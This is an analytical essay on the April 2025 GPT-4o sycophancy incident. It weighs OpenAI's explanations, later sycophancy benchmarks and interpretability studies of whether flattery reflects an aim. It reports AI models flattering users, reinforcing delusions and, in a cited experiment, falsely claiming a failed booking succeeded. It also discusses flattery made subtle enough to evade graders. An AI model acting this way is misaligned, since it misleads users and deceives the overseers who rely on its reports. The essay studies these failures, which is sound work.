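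It was a mistake to treat the A/B result as a rebuttal to the testers, because on the question of flattery it was, if anything, weak support for them. Suppose testers say that 60 per cent of flattering updates feel off, and 20 per cent of others. Their unease then counts 3 to 1 in favour of flattery. If the A/B win is independent of their unease once we know whether the model flatters, the two together count 4.8 to 1 in favour, and the probability of flattery rises from the initial 20 per cent to about 55 per cent.

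Before deciding whether to release or abandon the update, OpenAI could also have sent a few hundred ordinary prompts to both versions and counted how often each gave undeserved praise. That would have been a fairly severe test of the claim that the update was fine, and it would have cost very little compared with training the model.

Georgetown Law still lists basic questions about the decision, including who authorised the release and how the update scored on the company's own benchmarks. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B test results look good.

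### Easy to find, but only by looking

If the April update flattered users in response to 30 per cent of ordinary prompts, someone checking 20 replies for flattery would have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing some. A test that only marked 10,000 answers to mathematics questions right or wrong would record no flattery, even if half the answers began by flattering the user.

How common a failure is depends on the model and the prompts people send it, but how easy it is to find also depends on what testers look for. Anthropic's researchers constructed the blackmail scenario by rewriting it repeatedly, while users met GPT-4o's flattery without any effort. A company's testers may still find failures like blackmail first if they have spent months looking for them and never counted how often the model flatters users.

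According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI had far more information than any outsider about what ChatGPT was telling people, but it still didn't see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

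The tests before release were not designed to catch flattery, so the fact that they did not show it was poor evidence that it was rare. They could give much better evidence about failures they were designed to catch, such as a drop in mathematical ability.

### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" model 0.040.

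The GPT-4o in this comparison was "the most recent GPT-4o model". OpenAI doesn't give that model's date, but it had withdrawn the April update more than three months earlier, so the 0.145 is a score for a later GPT-4o. The April update may well have scored worse, but OpenAI hasn't published a score for it.

The system card describes these numbers only as scores reflecting the level of sycophancy. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports OpenAI as saying that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent, which treats the scores as shares of replies. Even if they are, 14.5 per cent probably overstates how often GPT-4o flattered people in general, because the company chose messages that "could elicit a bad response".

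OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests of GPT-5. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. This is much closer to the evidence we would want about April, because the replies came from real use and nobody picked them for being outrageous. It also shows that an A/B test can reveal sycophancy if someone grades the replies for it as well as counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI published only the relative change, so a fall of 69 per cent could mean from 10 per cent of replies to about 3 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

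OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. It isn't clear from the system card whether the same grading procedure produced the published results. If it did, a low score could mean the model flatters less, or that it has learned to flatter in ways the grader overlooks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, worries about this in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. He thinks making obnoxious flattery subtler is a large improvement for now, but that training against the visible behaviour won't work in the long run.

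Kirgis and colleagues provide some independent support for OpenAI's result. In their simulated conversations through ChatGPT itself, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, although it still showed a good deal of bad behaviour.

### The 2026 figures

OpenAI's sycophancy score is hard to follow any further. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has a section on mental health but none on sycophancy. The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI now reports tests that use simulated users in long conversations about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. In the self-harm conversations, newer models followed OpenAI's policies in roughly 99 per cent of responses, against 86 per cent for an earlier model, according to company figures that Digital Trends relayed from the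 Wall Street Journal.

These tests cover some of the most dangerous forms of agreement, but a model could do well on all of them and still call every user's outline groundbreaking.

In August 2026 two of OpenAI's testing methods gave conflicting results. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in an experiment with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The decline may hardly matter in practice, because the simulations are deliberately difficult, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Suppose 1 conversation in 2,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of these that go badly doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. In a million conversations, the number of bad ones would rise from about 5 to about 10, which could easily be chance. OpenAI didn't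 give the size of its experiment, so we can't tell how likely it was to detect a decline.

Outside evaluators have published more. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, released results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and users in a mental health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, while GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82 per cent. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, and warns that they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used. The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but many of the 157 simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary prompts.

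*FIGS* (2026) comes closer to measuring sycophancy directly. It grades 390 transcripts of longer conversations for each model on a scale from 1 to 4, and counts any score of 2 or more as a failure. With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in about 54 per cent of transcripts and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, in about 27 per cent. If only the worst score counts as a failure, the figures drop to about 13 and 3 per cent. Astra looks better either way, but whether sycophancy is now common or fairly rare in Sol depends heavily on which scores count as failures.

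The prompt also mattered a great deal. When the researchers switched to what they call a factual prompt, Sol's failure rate fell to about 7 per cent and Astra's to about 3. But xAI's Grok 4.6 did worse on calibrated validation, a separate measure that is part of an attempt to assess sycophancy without penalising empathy. Its failure rate on that measure rose from 26 to 40 per cent, an increase that a company testing only for flattery would have missed.

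A sycophancy test's result also depends on which conversations it includes. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranks Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic of the models it tested, with GPT-5.4 in the middle and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most sycophantic. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work, so a test made up of office disputes would make them look less sycophantic than they are.

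## What the company's account establishes about the cause

Almost all the direct evidence about why GPT-4o started flattering people more in April 2025 comes from two paragraphs in OpenAI's post of 2 May. Sycophancy scores measure how much a model flatters people, but they don't show why that amount changed.

OpenAI wrote that the April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The company's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It described only one change in any detail, a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had "likely" amplified the shift.

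OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, which is a weaker claim than saying that the thumbs-up button caused the flattery. It didn't estimate how much each change contributed, what the primary reward signal measured, or how much influence that signal lost. It also didn't explain how fresher data, which isn't obviously a reward signal, could have weakened one.

### How harmless changes can add up

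The mechanism OpenAI described is at least coherent, as some invented scores show. Suppose a candid reply earns 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply earns 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback carries a share w of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the scores are

candid: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

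The flattering reply wins once w passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

Suppose an update makes two changes, each of which moves 0.25 of the weight from the primary signal to user feedback. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.6. With both, feedback has half the weight and the flattering reply scores higher, 0.7 to 0.65. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would find nothing wrong with either.

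Even a change that had nothing to do with flattery could have "played a part". Suppose feedback has 0.4 of the weight and the primary signal 0.6, and the candid reply scores 0.68 to the flattering reply's 0.66. The engineers then add a signal for up-to-date facts, on which both replies score the same, and give it 0.1 of the weight, taken from the primary signal. The flattering reply now scores 0.01 higher than the candid one.

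Reinforcement learning can turn such a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour, because training keeps making the higher-scoring kind of reply more likely. In the first example, the candid reply scores 0.006 higher when w is 0.42, and the flattering reply scores 0.008 higher when w is 0.44. A real model would probably change more gradually as w increases, because the weight at which flattering replies start to score higher would vary between prompts.

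### Was it the system prompt?

The first explanation from inside OpenAI was different. On 28 April, the day after the Sunday night patch, researcher Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had found "an antidote".

Willison (2025) printed the wording before and after the patch in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and adapt to the user's preference over the course of the conversation, and asked for natural, authentic conversation and "genuine curiosity". The patch replaced all this with "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user", the instruction against flattery, and a request for professionalism and "grounded honesty that best represents OpenAI and its values".

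Willison notes reports that the "vibe" phrase was in the prompt long before the behavior changed. If so, the phrase can't explain the sudden change by itself. The prompt also didn't ask for praise, though people had reason to suspect the wording, since a model that matches the mood of someone excited about a bad idea will sound excited too. The phrase could still have contributed if the new weights made the model follow it more strongly.

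Readers could also draw the wrong conclusion from McLaughlin's word "antidote." Even if the new prompt reduced the flattery, that wouldn't show that the old one caused it, because an instruction not to flatter might help whatever the source of the problem.

An OpenAI researcher with far better access than any outsider seems to have publicly named the wrong cause, since the company later ruled out the "vibe" phrase. OpenAI published its longer account only four days after his post, which is a reason to take its words "early assessment" seriously.

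### Memory and personality

The update included changes to memory, and there is now better evidence that memory can make models more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on 3,298 messages designed to draw out undeserved agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

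The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. The profiles were also synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the test doesn't estimate what happens in deployed products, where memories may be sparse or noisy. The test makes memory a plausible contributor to the April flattery, but it doesn't show whether memory changed enough that week to matter.

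Some people suspected that OpenAI had wanted a flattering model. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, argued that the company needed to keep its users coming back and that flattery was the easiest way to do it. He thought OpenAI's mistake was to make the flattery too obvious. His main evidence about training was a remark by Mikhail Parakhin, formerly a lead at Microsoft Bing, that people are "ridiculously sensitive" to honest opinions of themselves and that models therefore have to be trained to be sycophantic. Romero inferred that OpenAI had told the people who rate its training examples to reward flattery.

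That inference is weak because Parakhin didn't work for OpenAI and was giving a general view of what chatbots need. Romero himself saw no such intention in the old system prompt and concluded that the flattery was partly deliberate and partly accidental.

OpenAI deliberately adjusted the model's personality. In its post of 29 April, it said it had meant to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective" and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its account of 2 May doesn't mention a personality adjustment in the list of changes, though the adjustment may be one of the unnamed "others".

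OpenAI could have wanted a more supportive model without wanting a sycophantic one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how aiming for supportiveness can lead to sycophancy. They asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user.

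They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards based on such rules. For each of 20 values, they trained one version with a rule that emphasised the value and another with a rule that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first version was more sycophantic than the second in all 20 pairs. The gap averaged only about 3 percentage points, but it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce the effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

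Deliberate tuning and the feedback reward are therefore compatible explanations. A company that wants a friendlier model may add user ratings to its training because the ratings measure friendliness.

### What the rollback can and can't separate

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the sycophancy, if we accept OpenAI's statement that the restored version was more balanced. It doesn't show which part was responsible, because OpenAI removed every part at once. OpenAI named three changes and said there were others. The three named changes alone allow seven possible combinations: any one of them, any pair, or all three.

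Researchers usually separate the effects of individual changes with an ablation, in which they retrain the model with one change removed and see whether the fault remains. OpenAI hasn't published one for the April update, and outsiders can't run one because they don't have the training data or the reward signals.

Even an ablation can mislead if changes combine as OpenAI thinks they did. In the example with two changes of 0.25 each, removing either one stops the flattery, so each looks like the whole cause. If there are three such changes, together giving feedback 0.75 of the weight, removing any one leaves it with 0.5, which is still above the threshold. The model keeps flattering, so each change seems to have had no effect. To find the cause, researchers would also have to test combinations, which for three changes means training eight versions.

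An easier check would be for OpenAI to take pairs of replies to the same prompt, one flattering and one candid, and see which each reward signal scored higher. This would show which signals favoured flattery, though it wouldn't prove that any of them had changed the model's behaviour. If OpenAI ran this check for the April update, it hasn't published the results.

### How far to trust OpenAI's explanation

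OpenAI's admission that the update was sycophantic is easier to believe because it went against the company's commercial interest. This applies less to OpenAI's explanation of the cause, since it is more comfortable for a company to say that several good changes interacted badly than that it rewarded whatever kept people coming back.

Blaming human ratings for sycophancy can also be convenient for developers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that this explanation places the source in users' preferences rather than developers' decisions, even though developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement. OpenAI did, however, write that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility.

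Researchers had warned for years that training on human approval could produce flattery, so OpenAI might well have blamed feedback before investigating very far. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that it would blame feedback if feedback was the main cause, and a 45 per cent chance if something else was. Its statement then favours feedback by only 2 to 1, and someone who started at even odds should end up about two-thirds sure that feedback was the main cause.

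Several details make OpenAI's account more credible. The company voluntarily named a particular signal it had added, and it blamed feedback in both posts. It also said it would change how it collected and used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, although it did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

In its 29 April post, OpenAI described using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models as normal practice, but in its 2 May post it described the reward based on them as an addition in this update. Both may be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way. Users also found the late March version too flattering. The reward added in April can't explain those complaints, and we don't know how much the ratings had already influenced that version.

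### Do people reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation is correct only if people at least sometimes rate flattering replies higher, and training on those ratings makes a model flatter users more. Other researchers have tested both claims.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which reply people preferred in 15,000 pairs. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 per cent.

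Raters in such studies are usually judging someone else's conversation. In another experiment by Sharma and colleagues, raters chose between a truthful reply and a sycophantic one that supported a mistaken belief, but they didn't hold that belief themselves. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up might be rating praise of their own poem, so users may well be more drawn to flattery than those raters were.

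More recent data suggest that the preference for agreeable replies is real but uneven. In three large sets of human choices, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and much of the preference was for agreement with true claims.

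Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's ratings. Users of this public site vote between two models' answers to their own messages. The difference there rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. For such claims, the difference was slightly negative in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study diverse values.

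The weaker users' preference for flattery, the more weight the feedback signal needed to change which reply won. In the first invented example, the flattering reply scored 0.9 on feedback and the candid one 0.5. If the flattering reply had scored only 0.55, it wouldn't have won until feedback had about 86 per cent of the weight. So if thumbs ratings favoured flattery only slightly on most topics, the new signal would have needed a very large share of the weight to cause the April flattery by itself. With less weight, it could still have made the flattering reply win in conversations where people especially wanted agreement.

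### Does training on ratings make models flatter?

About five months before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what OpenAI describes (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

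Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

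The results from Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to flatter when users reward flattery. The results don't show how often real users do so, because another language model supplied the ratings and the researchers had set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The conditions were also more extreme than those at OpenAI. The ratings were the model's whole reward, whereas OpenAI combined user ratings with a primary signal that discouraged flattery.

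The results are mixed when the reward is more realistic. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, which used a scoring model trained partly on human preferences. The assistant became more likely to give more positive feedback on work that users said they liked or had written, which is close to what ChatGPT's users complained about. But when the researchers used the same scoring model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude, two other kinds of sycophancy fell. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

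Yang and colleagues pursue that last point much further by testing three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the copies that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training (training on which of two replies people or models prefer) scored at least 92 per cent as high as the copies that had gone through both. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

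In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Few people would have suspected that stage, which illustrates why each part of the training needs to be tested even when there is already a plausible explanation.

This finding seriously challenges the idea that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy in general. It challenges OpenAI's explanation less, because that explanation concerns a sudden increase between two versions of GPT-4o that had both gone through every stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning could produce most of a model's sycophancy even if a new reward signal caused the latest increase. The finding may also help explain the flattery that users noticed before OpenAI added the new signal.

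We should be careful about applying it to GPT-4o. The three models are small, and their preference data didn't come from the thumbs ratings of millions of users. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so people's preferences may have entered it indirectly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also reports that an early finding of sycophancy in models with only pre-training did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

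### The goblins

A year after the April update, OpenAI published a much better account of a more trivial fault, its models' new habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the explanation came days after the company released code instructing GPT-5.5 never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

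According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff examined its verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, they found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could then choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

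The company then compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked. A comparison like this is easy to run and would have been very useful for the April update.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy system prompt, so it didn't directly explain the mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tracked the words during training, found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt, and concluded that the habit had spread. The company had also reused some of the model's own responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger.

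This is still a company's account of its own private data, and OpenAI didn't report retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed. But it named the reward, compared responses to the same task, and checked whether the word was just becoming more popular online. The goblin problem was also easier to study than sycophancy, because a program can count mentions of goblins, while somebody has to judge whether praise is deserved. OpenAI also had little to gain from blaming one cause of goblins over another.

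The goblin case makes the April explanation somewhat more plausible because it shows that a reward OpenAI meant for something else could produce a conspicuous habit nobody had asked for. It also shows how much evidence OpenAI can provide about a cause when it investigates for months and publishes the results.

### What a known cause predicts

Complaints show where a failure has already appeared. If we know its cause, we can also predict where the failure will appear next, including in conversations nobody has posted.

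The rival explanations of the April flattery differ over which users should have seen it. If the system prompt was the main cause, programmers who used the same weights without that prompt should have seen much less flattery. If memory was the main cause, people with new accounts should have seen little of it. If the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the main cause, both groups should have seen it, especially when they wanted approval more than information. OpenAI could have checked these predictions against its own records, but outsiders have too few dated reports with known settings to do the same.

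Rewarding a model for good user ratings should also produce failures that don't look like flattery. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model had to book something for a user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error earned bad ratings, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered out obvious lies during training, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. A developer who believes ratings caused the April flattery should therefore check for false reports of success as well as undeserved praise. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions doing so.

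OpenAI hedged its explanation, which limits what we can predict from it. If ratings tend to reward flattery regardless of what else is used in training, every company that trains on them has reason to worry. But if the fault required a particular combination of changes, another company could use the same ratings safely, and OpenAI might avoid the problem by adjusting a few weights.

OpenAI could be more specific about the goblins. Once it knew what to look for, it searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality.

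## What the flattery shows about the model's aims

People described GPT-4o's flattery as one of its goals, though it would be odd to say the same of GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins, which training had reinforced. Just before the rollback, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Goldman that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Writing as sjadler on 8 May, he described the model as "disobeying OpenAI's goals". OpenAI itself wrote that the update "aimed to please the user".

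The impression that the model aims to please comes partly from how people talk about sycophancy. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), researchers usually call a model sycophantic if it adapts its output "to please users". That definition includes a purpose, so anyone who applies it to a gushing reply will conclude that the model was trying to please, without any evidence of its purpose.

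### Habits and aims

A waiter who says "excellent choice" after every order has a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. He may also have an aim, an outcome that his behaviour is directed at, such as a bigger tip. Counting his compliments won't tell us whether he does, but giving him a customer who is known to tip well for frankness might. If he is after tips, he will tell that customer when a dish is bad.

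We can ask the same question about a language model without supposing that it is conscious or has feelings. We can say the model has goals if it adjusts its behaviour to keep producing the same outcome, and if knowing that outcome helps us predict what it will do in new situations. Adler pointed out to Goldman that OpenAI's Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy. This shows that the flattery was not what OpenAI wanted, but not that it was directed at anything.

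### Four explanations of the same compliment

The least dramatic explanation is that the flattery is a matter of style, that training made praise more likely, just as it made mentions of goblins more likely, and that the model isn't using praise to affect the reader.

A second possibility is that the model's replies are aimed at winning the user's approval. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes sycophancy in general this way, as a "learned objective proxy (approval-seeking)" that better instructions won't fix.

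The replies might instead be aimed at whatever training rewarded. User ratings were only one of OpenAI's reward signals, so on this view the model pleases the user as a means to a high score and would stop wherever something else scored better.

The model may instead be playing a supportive character, with flattery as part of the role. OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's "default personality". A supportive character might be trying to help the user, even if that makes the user dislike it.

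All four explanations predict flattery when someone shares an outline or a poem. None predicts whether it should appear in 10 per cent of replies or 40, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them would stay near 1 even with many more reports or a precise measurement of the rate.

The explanations predict different behavior in less common situations. The table gives the most natural prediction of each, though a determined defender could adjust some of them.

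| Situation | Style | User's approval | Training reward | Supportive character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user shares an average poem | Praise | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| A user who respects only harsh critics shares a good poem | Praise | Invented faults | Whatever scored well with such users | Warm praise |
| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Cheerful but honest report | False claim of success | False claim, if that scored well | Sympathetic, honest report |
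| The model can raise its own score by annoying the user | No effect | Leaves the score alone | Raises the score | Leaves the score alone |

In the second situation the poem has to be good, because a candid model would criticise a bad one. The user also has to reveal his taste in passing, perhaps by mentioning that he left his last editor for being too nice, because a model ordered to be harsh may just be following the instruction.

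Suppose a model that aims at approval would invent faults in 60 per cent of such cases, and a model with only a habit of praise would do so in 5 per cent. If we chose five good poems in advance and the model invented faults in three of them, that result would be about 300 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. We would learn more about the model's aims from those five prompts than from all the screenshots of April 2025.

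### What ordinary reports can add

That comparison slightly understates the screenshots' value as evidence, because not every report was of a compliment. OpenAI said the April update also validated doubts and fuelled anger. A habit of praise doesn't predict that ChatGPT will take a furious user's side without complimenting them, so the style explanation also has to include a habit of agreeing with the user's mood. The variety of the reports, though not their number, is therefore some evidence about the model's aims.

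One viral post is weak evidence against the idea that the model was aiming for users' approval. When a user pointed out ChatGPT's sycophancy, it praised his self-awareness. If it was aiming for his approval, the obvious move was to stop flattering him. But it might have been aiming for his approval and been bad at getting it. The wider backlash is ambiguous in the same way. The update irritated a great many people, which could mean that the model wasn't aiming for their approval or that it did so clumsily.

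### Do the habits go together?

Scores on Syco-bench's different tests correlate only weakly, which fits a set of separate habits better than a common aim of winning approval. If models differed in how strongly their behaviour was aimed at approval, those that flatter most should also be the most likely to take the user's side or play along with delusions.

This is modest evidence at best. Noise in the tests can hide a strong relationship. If the true correlation between two tests were 0.8 and half the variation in each set of scores were noise, the observed correlation would be about 0.4. The correlations also don't show how GPT-4o's habits fitted together, because they are across models from different companies, and each model may have learned its own ways of pleasing people.

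A better clue is whether praise depends on the situation. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave models contributions from imaginary users such as children, engineers and therapists. They scored the praise in each reply, subtracted the amount the user deserved, and counted the rest as excessive. Users deserved more praise when their contribution was better than the researchers would expect from such a person. "Great job" is fine for a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but excessive for an engineer who does the same.

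Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning, compared with 1.3 per cent in economics and 0.3 per cent in chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9 per cent of replies about moral reasoning. Whether praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels.

A verbal tic that appeared in every kind of reply would have shown up in chemistry too. But style can depend on the topic, since a model may have learned from examples to be dry about chemistry and warm about ethics. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the approval explanation, because people who answer chemistry questions presumably enjoy praise as well.

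Bhattacharjee and colleagues' personalization results fit more than one explanation. Models agreed more when a profile of the user came directly before the message. A model that aims at approval would do this, but so would one with a character that tries to see things the user's way. An earlier conversation from somebody else also increased agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The social tone of the earlier text therefore seems to matter too, so the agreement could also be just a style that depends on tone.

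### Looking inside the models

Researchers have also looked for sycophancy in a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers find a "direction" for flattery by averaging the activations for replies that contain it and subtracting the average for replies that don't. They can then add this direction to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering, and see what changes.

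Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, did this for praise, for agreement with true claims and for agreement with false ones. They used simple sums and facts that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally, so a model that accepted 18 − 12 = 5 wasn't just bad at arithmetic. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

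Steering could change one behaviour mostly without affecting the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering false agreement changed it by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the largest effect on another behaviour averaged about 1 point. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by up to 7.9.

So the model's internal activity differs when it agrees with something false, even if the words look the same as honest agreement. This makes it less likely that sycophantic agreement is only a mistake about the facts. The separate directions also fit with separate habits, but they don't rule out a single aim, because a model can pursue one aim in different ways. Our waiter may compliment one customer's choice and agree with another's politics, and we could train him out of the compliments without changing his interest in tips.

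Models also differ in how separately they represent different kinds of sycophancy. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two ways of giving in to a user who pushes back: accepting a false claim, and endorsing an opinion after first staying neutral. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for one kind and tested it on the other, with scores where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In Gemma-3-12B, the classifier trained on false claims scored 0.98 on new examples of the same kind and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, its score fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Gemma seems to represent the two kinds in much the same way, unlike Llama. We can't tell from these results which model GPT-4o resembled.

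Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, come closest to looking for motives. In 948 situations involving social pressure, they instructed Gemma-2-9B to agree out of warmth, a desire for approval or a desire to avoid conflict. A classifier using only the text identified the instructed motive 57.8 per cent of the time, while one using the activations was right every time from layer 14 onwards.

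The classifier may have been detecting which instructions the model had read rather than the model's aim, because the researchers had put the motive in the instructions. It was still 96.7 per cent accurate when they removed the instructions and relied on the situations alone, but those situations also differed in wording. Jain and colleagues warn that the separation may reflect regularities in the text and not "genuine motivational states". Without special instructions, the model's activations were usually closest to the conflict-avoiding mode, while its replies most often resembled approval-seeking. If the model has a motive at all, someone judging it only by its replies might therefore pick the wrong one.

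### Evidence for a character

Other studies treat sycophancy as part of a personality. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) credits *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, with showing that steering a model along a direction for sycophancy can control it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* steered models with directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, which were not built to reduce sycophancy. In a Gemma model, the selected critical roles reduced the leaning towards sycophantic answers 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built direction did. In a Qwen model, the figure was 98 per cent.

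We would expect this if flattery is part of a character the model plays, since a model playing a stern judge is no longer playing a supportive friend. But judges also use less gushing language, so the style explanation predicts some reduction too. *Playing Devil's Advocate* cautions that the role directions may work by the same mechanism as the purpose-built one, even though they point a different way.

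It is also unclear what sort of character this would be. In preliminary work on four small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion.

### Measuring a trade-off between truth and kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, give "goals" a more exact meaning. They borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology. Somebody has baked a cake that the speaker privately gives between one and five stars, and the speaker must choose among eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The probability of a remark u is proportional to

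exp(α × (ω₁ × truth(u) + ω₂ × kindness(u) + ω₃ × image(u))).

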